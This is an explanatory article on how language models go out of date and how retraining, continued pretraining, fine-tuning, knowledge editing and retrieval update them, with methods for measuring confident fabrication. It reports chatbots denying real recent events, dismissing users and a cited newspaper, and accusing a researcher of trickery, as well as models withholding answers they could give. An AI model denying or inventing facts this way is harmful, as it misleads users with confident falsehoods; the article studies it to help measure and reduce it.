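# Updating a language model's knowledge after its cutoff: retraining, knowledge editing and the risk of fabrication

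## How language models go out of date, and the ways to update them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Nearly everything it can state about the world without looking anything up comes from its training text, which contains little or nothing from after a date called the knowledge cutoff. A post-cutoff fact is one that became true or known only after that date, such as an election result or a new safety standard. Developers can update a model by training it further on newer text or by altering particular facts inside it. Either kind of update may also change how readily the model states false things with confidence, especially about recent events that the update did not cover.

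### How facts enter a model, and why they stop

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a very large collection of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the correct tokens become slightly more probable. "Paris" becomes the likely continuation of "The capital of France is" because many documents contain some version of that sentence, not because someone entered the fact. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the frequency of a fact in the pretraining text strongly predicted whether the model could recall it. Earlier research, summarized in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026), found that the amount of factual knowledge a model can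 store grows in proportion to its number of weights.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models (about 44 million weights) on biographies of invented people and tracked what they learned. The models first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. Their performance then plateaued for a while before they learned which birthplace belonged to whom. Roughly speaking, such a model recalls a fact by first gathering the pieces of a name in an early attention layer, a part of the network that moves information between words. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, then act much like a database in which the name is the key and information about the person is the value. A late attention layer selects the item the sentence needs.

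In the same experiments, as soon as the models began to learn about the people in their training data, they also began to make confident wrong predictions about people who were not in it, though with less confidence than for the familiar names. This is an early form of fabrication, which means stating a specific falsehood as fact and which many papers call hallucination. The models were small and had not been trained in when to decline a question, so the result is better evidence of where fabrication starts than of how often a finished assistant does it.

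Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger model, with 32 billion weights, went through pretraining on about 5.5 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on selected text rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and a stage for long documents. Post-training then used example responses, pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Post-training mostly shapes behavior, including whether the model says "I don't know", and adds comparatively few facts.

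A language model's weights stay fixed after release, even as it converses with users. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) explains that major updates are rare because further training of a large model is often impractical and risks forgetting, in which the model loses answers it previously had right. The cutoff is also not always a single date. The researchers asked a range of models 1,713 questions drawn from recent news. As the events became more recent, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell in two steps, at February 2023 and December 2024, possibly because its developer had added only selected newer text. Models can also be wrong about their own cutoff. xAI's Grok-4 gave November 2023, about a year before the date the test results indicated.

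### What a model may do when asked about a later event

A model without access to newer information may abstain, give an outdated answer, deny that the event happened, or invent details.

Abstention means saying that one does not know instead of answering. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about things that do not exist. Asked for the location of the "Delta Air train crash", which never took place, Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B abstained, replying that there seemed to be no well-documented event of that name. Google's Gemma 3 12B invented details, giving the crash a second name and placing it in North Tarrytown, New York. A real event after the cutoff poses much the same problem, because the training data contains nothing about it either. But if the crash had been real and recent, Qwen's cautious reply would have come close to denying that it happened.

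An outdated answer was true before the cutoff and no longer is. In May and June 2025, public broadcasters in 18 countries tested four AI assistants for the European Broadcasting Union's study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2025), reported that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the pope to at least one tester, although he had already died. That mistake is easy to catch, but Pęzik and colleagues describe one that is harder to notice. They asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required intervention. The answer relied on older, less protective US thresholds, did not mention a European limit from February 2024, and gave no sign that the information might be old.

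Denial is the most striking of the four. On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, hours after the raid, Wired asked several chatbots about it, using the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," according to extracts in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. It added that Maduro was still in power and blamed the user's belief on sensational headlines and misinformation. The search service Perplexity also rejected the premise. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini did not make the mistake.

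The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, which explains why its weights held nothing about the raid but does not fully explain its answer. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly (*AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?*, Columbia Journalism Review, 2026). OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so it is more likely that ChatGPT ran a search only the second time. Even without a search, it could have said that its information ended in 2024 instead of telling a well-informed user that they were wrong.

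Giving a model correct information in the conversation does not always help either. Three days after the raid, the philosopher Brian Earp asked ChatGPT 5.2 why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had won the Nobel Peace Prize. Earp (2026) recounts in *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* that the chatbot denied she had won. When shown a passage from the New York Times, it said the newspaper was wrong and suggested a mix-up with the Sakharov Prize, a European human rights award. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes how a test version of Google's Gemini 3 with no internet connection accused the researcher Andrej Karpathy of trickery when he insisted on the date. These are single conversations, so they show that such denials happen but not how common they are. Rates of refusal after the cutoff vary widely from model to model.

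The difference between an outdated answer and a fabrication can be small. "Maduro is still in power" is an outdated answer, but "Maduro has not been captured", in reply to a user who has just mentioned the capture, is a denial. Denials count as fabrication here, as do invented details. Outdated answers are a separate category because they were once correct and a developer can often repair them by supplying the newer fact.

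### Ways to update a model

Full retraining means training a new model from scratch on the old and new text together, so every weight takes a new value. It is by far the most expensive method. Ettinger and colleagues report that training the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 GPUs, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU hour. Pretraining and the two stages between it and post-training took about 47 of those days. The pretraining run alone took about 1.05 million GPU hours, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). A smaller project, *EngGPT2* (2026), needed about 250,000 GPU hours on older hardware, at an estimated €500,000, and spent 94% of those hours on pretraining. Neither cost estimate includes the experiments that precede a final run.

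Continued pretraining resumes next-token training of an existing model on newer text. Developers usually mix in some older documents, a practice known as replay, to limit forgetting. The training can change any of the model's weights. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) updated models of 3 billion weights month by month on web pages from 2013 to 2024. On general web text, the best of these nearly matched a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, with 2.6 times less computation. Olmo 3's midtraining, which is the same operation with a different purpose, gives an idea of the cost in dollars. Two runs of 100 billion tokens each took about a day and a half on the full cluster, or roughly $74,000 at the same hourly rate. A developer who updates the pretrained model this way must then repeat the post-training.

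Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often questions with answers. Someone has to choose which facts to teach and write or generate the examples. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, used 24 examples per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact in everyday situations. Fine-tuning can adjust all the model's weights or train a small set of additional ones, called a LoRA adapter, which the developer then merges into the model. It needs little computation, and O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues ran their experiments on machines with one to eight GPUs. Much of the remaining effort goes into preparing the examples. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, used a larger language model to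 prepare theirs.

Knowledge editing changes a model's answers about particular facts through a small, targeted change to its weights or to an attached memory. Each fact is typically written as a subject, a relation and a new object, for example (United Kingdom, leader, Boris Johnson → Rishi Sunak). ROME, one of the best-known techniques, treats a feed-forward layer as the database described above and solves a least-squares problem to rewrite one entry in it. MEMIT extends the idea to thousands of facts across several layers. Editing aims for high locality, meaning that answers to unrelated questions stay the same. It needs no large corpus or long training run. *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (Wang, Stoll and colleagues, 2025), which surveys the main editing techniques, rates editing well for its precision and low computing needs but considers it unsuitable for large-scale data.

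Retrieval-augmented generation gives a model new information without changing its weights. When a user asks a question, the system searches for relevant documents and adds them to the model's input alongside the question. This requires no training, but each search adds computation and delay, so chatbots do not search for every question. An automatic routing system selects which questions trigger a search, and when it skips a search that was needed, the model answers from its weights alone. Retrieval also depends on the model using the documents, which models, especially smaller ones, do not always do.

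### Why accuracy on the new facts is not enough

The usual score for comparing these methods is the number of correct answers each updated model gives about taught facts, the post-cutoff facts that the update was meant to insert. This score doesn't measure how the model answers questions about untaught facts, the recent events that the update left out. Users will ask about those too, and no update can include everything that has happened since the cutoff. Suppose two methods each produce a model that answers 90 of 100 questions about taught facts correctly, so they receive the same score. On 100 questions about untaught facts, one model abstains 80 times and gives 20 false answers, while the other gives 100 false answers.

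Side effects of this kind are to be expected, because the model also uses the weights that an update changes for other answers. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model of 4 billion weights twenty invented facts, one after another. By the end, it answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen correctly when each fact had been taught by repeating a statement, and 46% when each had been taught through varied examples. A test of only the newest fact would have missed most of that loss. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned small models on biographies of new people, accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in the original biographies helped only partly.

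An update can also change how willing a model is to answer. Zheng and colleagues trained their models to prefer correct answers about new events over outdated answers, fabrications and needless abstentions. Because this could easily teach a model to answer everything, they also trained the models to prefer abstaining on questions about unknown people and events. Ordinary fine-tuning on questions with answers lacks this safeguard unless someone adds it.

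Most of the relevant experiments use open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 1 to 8 billion weights. The largest commercial systems may behave differently. In the models studied, researchers can measure how each method affects answers beyond the facts it was meant to change. This helps them determine which method leaves a model more likely to state falsehoods confidently about recent events.

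## Testing an updated model for confident fabrication

To test whether an update has made a model more prone to fabrication, a developer has to find the date when the model's knowledge actually ends, choose questions on both sides of that date, and score inventions separately from abstentions. The developer should ask the same questions before and after the update. Otherwise they can't tell whether the update caused the fabrications or the model was already making them.

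### Step 1: Find the real cutoff

Questions about events that the model shouldn't know about can test for fabrication only if it doesn't know the answers. If the stated cutoff is six months too early, the model may have learned some of those answers in pretraining. Answering these questions correctly won't show how it behaves when it doesn't know the answer.

Pęzik and colleagues designed LLMLagBench to measure a model's knowledge cutoff from its answers. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, grouped them by topic and day, and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, draft some 8,400 questions. By hand, they chose 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the news broke, about seven for each week. A question about who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024 met this standard, but one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 did not. They instructed each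 model to answer briefly, not to speculate, and to write "I don't know" if it did not know. DeepSeek-V3 compared each answer with a reference answer and gave it 0, 1 or 2 points. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human raters (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

The researchers put the scores in order of event date and used an algorithm called PELT to look for changepoints, the dates at which the average score shifts. PELT divides the timeline into segments so as to minimize

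total cost = Σ (misfit within each segment) + β × (number of changepoints)

A common measure of misfit is the squared distance of each score from its segment's average. The penalty β keeps the algorithm from adding a changepoint for every short run of bad answers. Nobody has to specify the number of changepoints in advance, so the method could find two separate drops for Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives some of the results, with the share of questions each model refused after its last changepoint.

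| Model | Developer's cutoff | Date the model gave | Measured changepoints | Refusals after the last one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Jan 2024 | 13% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Feb 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Mar 2023 | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | 95% |
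| GPT-4o (Aug 2024) | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | Jul 2024 | Mar 2024, Jun 2024 | 99% |

Of the models compared, only GPT-4o has a declared cutoff, a self-reported cutoff and a drop in accuracy that all fall on the same date. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b lost most of its accuracy ten months before its declared cutoff, and its self-reported cutoff was two years before that drop.

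Models differ widely in how often they refuse questions about events after their knowledge runs out. Gemma 3 4B averaged 0.14 points out of 2 after its changepoint, so at most 14% of its answers can have earned any credit. Since it refused only 13% of the questions, it must have attempted and failed at least 73% of them. Pęzik and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more prone to fabricate about recent events. However, Llama 3.1 8B refused 81% of the time and Mistral's Ministral 8B 92%, so post-training probably matters at least as much as size. Because Gemma 3 4B already refuses so rarely, an update can reduce its refusals much less than it can reduce Llama 3.1 8B's. A Polish model built on one of Mistral's models answered many questions about 2025 that the original had refused, which shows that further training can lower the refusal rate.

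A stated cutoff can also be too early. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, all about Chinese and US financial news and data. It describes each model's monthly accuracy as a high level followed by a straight decline to a low level. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached the low level in June 2026, four months after its stated cutoff, and GPT-6 Astra reached it two months after its own. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and two Claude Haiku models, the measured and stated cutoffs fell in the same month. Sol's four-month gap is uncertain, because resampling the questions gave dates from March to June. Its accuracy began to fall after November 2025, so its stated cutoff of February 16, 2026 lies in the middle of the decline.

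One reason a model may know about events after its stated cutoff is that the date may describe only part of its training data. OpenAI discloses that it collected some of GPT-6 Astra's data as late as August 6, 2026, more than three months after the model's stated cutoff. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that an advertised cutoff doesn't prove that the post-training data contain nothing later. Paleka, Goel and colleagues give a possible example in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, could not say when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. When they told it in the system prompt (the hidden instructions that precede a conversation) that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. They caution that the press had discussed such a visit in October, so the model may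 have guessed. System prompts can also supply later facts directly. The one for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

The measured date also depends on the kind of question. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested Llama 3.3 70B on US economic data, share prices and interest-rate decisions. The model's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but on the news questions in LLMLagBench its last changepoint came in September 2023. Meta states a cutoff of December 2023. A developer should therefore measure the cutoff with the same kind of question as the main test. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) does this by estimating an effective cutoff within the task under study. For some small models, tests find no cutoff. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored so low throughout LLMLagBench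 that there was no drop to detect, and *FinCutBench* detected no decline for Qwen3.5 4B. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which studies models trained only on historical text, points out that failing to recall later events shows a clean cutoff only if the model can recall earlier ones.

A model's report of its own knowledge is a reasonable first screen, but it does not replace measurement. For *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), researchers asked GPT-4o-mini about 20 events and excluded the 12 it reported as reliably known. The model may still have had some knowledge of the other eight. When Qian and colleagues tested GPT-5 on facts it had reported as unknown, it picked the right option 61% of the time, against about 27% by chance.

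Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not work either. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models still forecast much better when the outcome predated their cutoffs than when it came later. The instruction closed 48% of the gap. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the rest. On the same questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose cutoff was later than GPT-5.1's, had a forecast error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, asking GPT-5 to answer as of a past date cut the share of answers claiming prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, but accuracy barely changed, going from 76% to 75%.

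The untaught questions must therefore concern events that came after the model's training. Control questions should come from before the model's accuracy begins to fall, and untaught questions from after the decline ends. Paleka and colleagues suggest adding a few months as a buffer. For open-weight models, the release date is a safe limit. To compare several models, the developer can filter the questions separately for each, as *WorldReasoner* (2026) does, or use only events after every model's cutoff.

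### Step 2: Choose five groups of questions

If an update teaches a model that Keir Starmer became the UK's prime minister in July 2024, a full test needs five groups of questions.

| Group | Example | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Taught facts | Who became the UK's prime minister in July 2024? | Keir Starmer |
| Consequences of taught facts | Who was married to the UK's prime minister in August 2024? | Victoria Starmer |
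| Untaught facts from the same months | Who won the men's singles at Wimbledon in July 2024? | An abstention, or Carlos Alcaraz |
| Invented events | Which country won the World Lantern Games in July 2024? | An abstention, or a reply that the model knows of no such event |
| Pre-cutoff controls | Who was the UK's prime minister in August 2017? | Theresa May |

Questions about the taught facts test whether the update worked. Each fact should be tested in several wordings, because a model may learn to complete one sentence without being able to use the fact elsewhere. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) describes how standard tests of knowledge editing check the original wording, rewordings and unrelated facts. Newer tests also check the consequences of a fact. For example, a model that has been taught who the new prime minister is might be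 asked to name the prime minister's spouse. If it names the previous prime minister's wife, it has learned the sentence but not updated what follows from it.

The most important part of the test is the set of untaught facts, which should resemble the taught facts in subject, date and phrasing, so that the main difference is whether the update included them. If the taught facts were all about elections and the untaught ones all about tennis, the results could just reflect how well the model knows tennis.

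The test needs questions about both real and invented events. A model that accepts whatever a user mentions will never be wrong about whether a real event happened, so only the invented events can expose this habit. The real events are needed to catch a model that denies every unfamiliar event, because it would look careful if it were asked only about invented ones.

The pre-cutoff controls measure forgetting and also guard against a misleadingly low fabrication rate. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never fabricates, but it is useless. If an updated model fabricates less on untaught facts but also starts abstaining on things it knew before, it has become less willing to answer in general.

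The number of questions also matters, because small tests can miss differences that users would notice. For a share p measured on n questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If a model fabricates on 36% of the questions, the margin is about 9 percentage points either way with 100 questions and about 3 with 1,000.

Researchers have taken post-cutoff facts from real news, from simulated future events and from deliberate changes to known facts.

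Real news is closest to what users ask about. Its main weakness is contamination, since the model may have seen the events in training. Writing the questions afterwards also introduces a bias, because journalists seldom report what did not happen. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one news-based dataset. They estimate that over 90% of its questions were too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, such as whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Other questions are easy to guess from past values. For 47% of the numerical facts that Qian and colleagues collected, the option nearest to the previous month's value was correct. The Federal Reserve left its interest rate unchanged in 78% of the months they examined. They excluded the easy numerical questions, and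 for the interest-rate decisions they gave rises, cuts and unchanged months equal weight.

Simulated events avoid contamination, because no training text can describe something that someone has just made up. Zheng and colleagues set theirs in 2030 to 2035. But simulated events are less realistic, because text written by a language model about imaginary elections has fewer contradictions and corrections than real reporting. A future date may also make a model abstain when it would have answered the same question about last month.

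Counterfactual edits replace a true fact with a false one, such as a new location for a famous landmark. Researchers adopted them because unedited models already gave a high probability to many of the "new" answers in an older test, and a counterfactual answer almost certainly isn't in the training data. However, a counterfactual contradicts a great deal that the model has learned, while most news adds to older knowledge or replaces one item in it. A method that struggles with counterfactual edits may therefore have no trouble adding the result of last week's election. Scoring is also awkward because the answer counted as correct is false.

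A sensible test uses real news for the taught and untaught facts and adds invented events as a separate group. Counterfactual edits are mainly useful for comparison with older research on knowledge editing.

### Step 3: Classify and score the answers

Each answer should be classed as right, outdated, fabricated or an abstention. Only questions about things that change, such as who holds an office, can have outdated answers. A hedged answer like "I think it was Norway, but I'm not certain" is still fabricated if Norway is wrong, although it should receive a low confidence score. Some studies give hedging its own class. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), which tests 17 models on impossible programming requests, separates confident fabrication from "hedged compliance", in which the model expresses doubt but still does what the user asked. Confident fabrication was the most common behavior in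 every model.

The judge, whether a person or another model, needs rules for difficult cases. A model asked for the date of George Foreman's death might reply that he is still alive as of 2025. Pęzik and colleagues warn that their judge could give such a reply a high score because it sounds reasonable. A rule that denying an event the user has mentioned counts as fabrication would cover this case. Using a program to search the answer for the expected words takes less work but is less reliable. In an example from Pohl and colleagues, a model had to complete the sentence "Alcide De Gasperi worked in". It wrote about the politician's time in the Italian Parliament and then added that he was born in Rome. The program wrongly marked the answer correct because it contained the expected word, "Rome".

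Open questions are much better than fixed options for finding fabrication. A true/false question gives the model no chance to invent a name or a number, and a guess is right half the time. A multiple-choice question supplies the details, and a model that would otherwise abstain has to pick an option. *FinCutBench* shows how much a forced choice can conceal. Li, Wan and colleagues gave five models the same 1,800 questions from January to September 2026, first with four options and then with "I don't know" as a fifth. The last column is calculated from the other figures they report.

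| Model | Right when it had to choose | Abstained when it could | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 96.4% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 87.4% | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 37.5% | 84.6% | 10.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.6% | 82.9% | 9.8% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.0% | 63.7% | 18.9% | 17.4% |

When they had to choose, Terra and the DeepSeek model did about equally well. When they could abstain, Terra gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-6 Astra was almost never wrong, but it also withheld many answers it could have given, since it scored 53.8% in the forced test, far above the 25% expected from guessing.

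The test format can change which update method looks best. Pohl and colleagues applied several editing methods to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. One common test checks only whether the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one, so a model can pass it and still write a different answer. On that test, MEMIT scored highest at 87%, while placing the new facts in the prompt scored 79%. When the model had to write its own answer, MEMIT fell to 46% and the prompt method scored highest at 51%.

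#### Measuring confidence

To separate confident fabrications from tentative ones, the developer needs to score the model's confidence in each answer. The score can be based on token probabilities, the confidence stated in the answer, or how often the answers agree when the question is repeated.

Token probability is the probability the model gave to the words of its answer. Reading it takes no extra questions, but closed models often do not provide the necessary access. It also depends on wording, because a model that is sure of a fact may divide its probability among several ways of phrasing it. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) tested more than twenty models of up to 12 billion weights, comparing the probabilities of a fixed list of candidate answers for each fact. Most models were overconfident with a single wording. The best-calibrated measure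 averaged the probability of the chosen answer over five rewordings, counting zero whenever a rewording produced a different answer. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 27 to 5 percentage points for Gemma 3 4B, and from 9 to 5 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Stated certainty is the model's answer when someone asks how sure it is, given as a percentage or in words such as "high" or "very low". This method works with any chatbot, but the answers tend to be too high. In June 2026, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, by Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, identified one reason. Models rated the same answer as more likely to be correct when it appeared to be their own. The study gave six open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion weights, a question and a possible answer, presented either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's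 message. When the answer appeared to be the model's own, its stated confidence was on average 18 percentage points higher as a percentage and 27 points higher in words. The difference was 16 points with P(True), a method that asks the model whether the answer is correct and reads the probability of the word "true".

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same pattern with open-ended questions and with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which rated its own answers 11 percentage points higher. The models' confidence in four mutually exclusive options should have added up to 100%, but when the options appeared as their own answers, the total averaged between about 198% and 315%, depending on the method. Testers can easily reduce this overconfidence, though not remove it, by putting the model's answer into a new user message before asking how likely it is to be right.

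Repeated sampling means asking the same question perhaps ten times, with some randomness in the output, and counting how often the most common answer appears. If a model names the same tennis champion nine times out of ten, its confidence is 0.9. This also works with closed models, but it multiplies the number of queries. It is especially weak after an update, because a model that has firmly learned something false will repeat it every time. Kissling and colleagues tried a similar count using five rewordings. The count did worse than the measure that also used probabilities, with a Brier score of 0.110 against 0.076 for Llama 3.1 8B. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better.

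For open-weight models, token probability averaged over rewordings is the best-supported measure of confidence. For closed models, a developer can combine repeated sampling with the model's stated percentages, moving the answer into the user's message before asking for the percentage. The method and the chat format must stay the same before and after the update. Post-training alone can change calibration a great deal. On general-knowledge questions, Gemma 3 4B had a calibration error of 0.06 in its pretrained form and 0.42 as a chat assistant. Anyone who compared a pretrained model with an updated assistant could easily attribute that difference to the update.

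#### Calibration error and the risk-coverage curve

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. The developer sorts the N answers into bins by confidence, for example 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on. For each bin m, nₘ is the number of answers, confₘ their average confidence and accₘ the share that are right. Then

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

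A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0. Because the formula uses absolute values, it does not show whether the model is too sure or not sure enough. The signed version does:

signed error = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × (confₘ − accₘ) = average confidence − accuracy

A positive signed error means overconfidence, and a negative one means underconfidence. Opposite errors can cancel out in the signed error, so both it and the ECE are necessary. Suppose a model gives half its answers at a confidence of 0.9 and gets 70% of them right, and gives the other half at 0.3 and gets 50% right. Its signed error is 0, but its ECE is 0.2. Kissling and colleagues also found that calibration improved as the number of answer options increased, so calibration errors from different question formats are not comparable.

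The risk-coverage curve shows whether confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. The developer ranks the answers from most to least confident and moves down the list. After the first k answers, the coverage is k/N, and the risk rₖ is the share of those k answers that are wrong. The area under the curve is the average risk:

AURC = (1/N) × Σₖ rₖ

A lower area under the risk-coverage curve is better. If four answers, in order of falling confidence, are right, wrong, right and wrong, the error rates among the first one, two, three and four answers are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The area is their average, 0.33. It would be 0.21 if both right answers came first. Only the order counts, so a model could overstate every confidence by 30 points and have the same area, though the overstatement would show up in its ECE.

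Nearly every answer about untaught facts will be wrong, so the area under the curve for those questions alone will be close to 1 for any model. Pooling them with the pre-cutoff controls is more informative because it shows whether the model assigns lower confidence to its answers about untaught facts. Models that abstain at different rates also have curves of different lengths, so the developer should compare them over the same range of coverage or require an answer to every question in a separate run.

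Neither measure counts how often a user would receive a confident falsehood. For that, the simplest figure is the confident fabrication rate:

confident fabrication rate = fabricated answers with confidence of at least 0.8 / all questions in the group

The 0.8 threshold is a convention, so the result is worth checking at 0.7 and 0.9 as well. The denominator includes abstentions, so a model that answers less often has fewer chances to mislead.

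#### A worked example

Suppose two updated models receive the same 1,000 questions about facts they were not taught, and none of their wrong answers are outdated. The numbers here are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions | 800 | 200 |
| Right answers | 20 | 80 |
| Fabricated answers | 180 | 720 |
| Fabricated with confidence of at least 0.8 | 60 | 360 |
| Accuracy on all questions | 2% | 8% |
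| Accuracy when it answers | 10% | 10% |
| Confident fabrication rate | 6% | 36% |

Model B scores higher than Model A on accuracy, the usual measure (8% against 2%), but it also produces six times as many confident fabrications. Both models are right 10% of the time when they answer, so B's higher accuracy comes from more guessing rather than more knowledge. B answers four times as many questions, and each answer is 1.5 times as likely to be a confident fabrication (45% against 30%), which accounts for the factor of six. With 1,000 questions, the margins of error on the confident fabrication rates are about 1.5 points for A and 3 points for B, far too small to explain the difference.

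Calibration error would understate the problem. If model A's average confidence in its answers were 0.55 and model B's were 0.70, their signed errors would be 0.45 and 0.60. B would look only a third worse, because the calculation leaves out the questions on which a model abstained.

Some users may still prefer Model B because it gives 60 more right answers, but whether it is better for them depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer is worth 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c, Model A scores 20 − 180c and Model B scores 80 − 720c. Model B scores higher only if c is less than 1/9, meaning a wrong answer does less than a ninth as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true in a pub quiz, but probably not for a question about a new drug warning.

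## Updating by retraining or continued pretraining

Full retraining and continued pretraining both train a model on ordinary documents. A developer can therefore add months of news without choosing each fact, but has less control over which facts the model learns.

### How to run an update

The developer starts by collecting text from after the cutoff. Open projects often take it from Common Crawl, a free archive that publishes regular snapshots of the web, and filter out advertisements and other poor text. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of educational pages, and took only snapshots from after each model's cutoff. But a recent snapshot still contains plenty of old text. Only 30 to 40% of the web addresses were new to Common Crawl. It had collected the rest before, though some of those pages had since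 been revised.

Removing every page that resembles an older one would leave fresher text, but it could also discard updated facts, because a revised page may differ from the old version in only a few of them. For this reason, Li and colleagues removed near-copies only within each month when they built the TiC-LM benchmark. Filtering can also catch false pages planted for models to train on.

The developer also decides how much older text to replay. If the budget for month t is B tokens and a share α goes to that month's text, then

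new text = αB

text from each earlier month = (1 − α)B / (t − 1)

Li and colleagues tried setting α, the share of the training budget given to new text, to 1/2 and to 1/t, where t is the number of months so far. The second setting gives every month the same amount, so new text makes up only 1% of the training by the hundredth month.

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. It is usually low by the end of pretraining, so the developer raises it for the update and then gradually lowers it again. If the rate is too low, the model learns little, and if it is too high, the new text overwrites older knowledge. For monthly updates, Li and colleagues got the best results with a peak rate of 0.0001, a thirtieth of the original peak. The best rate depends on the goal. When Öncel and colleagues updated Gemma 3 1B at many rates, its score on news questions was highest at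 a rate of 0.00003, while its average on general tests was still rising at ten times that rate. They advise tuning the rate on a separate set of the questions that matter most.

The update can change all the weights or train a LoRA adapter. An adapter leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B, multiplied by a scaling factor s:

W′ = W + s × BA

An adapter's rank is the width of its thin matrices. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix holds 16 million numbers, and an adapter of rank 128 trains about 1 million. With Llama 3.2 3B, Öncel and colleagues raised the score on news from after the cutoff from 0.484 to 0.540 by training all the weights, to 0.525 with rank 128 and to 0.534 with rank 256. The adapters saved memory but not time, because every training step still runs through the whole model. They also make an update easy to undo, since the original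 weights stay intact.

When the developer repeats the post-training, they may need to revise the old examples. Any that train the model to state its previous cutoff, or to decline questions about a year it has now learned about, will work against the update.

### Monthly updates compared with retraining

For their monthly updates, Li and colleagues used 114 Common Crawl snapshots, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained each model on 110 billion tokens from the first month and divided the rest of its budget equally among the other 113. With a total budget of 440 billion tokens, each update used about 2.9 billion. For comparison, they retrained seven models, each on text from all the months up to its cutoff. These seven needed 1.16 trillion tokens in total, so the monthly updates took 2.6 times less computation.

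The main measure was log perplexity on web pages kept out of the training:

log perplexity = average of −log P(correct next token)

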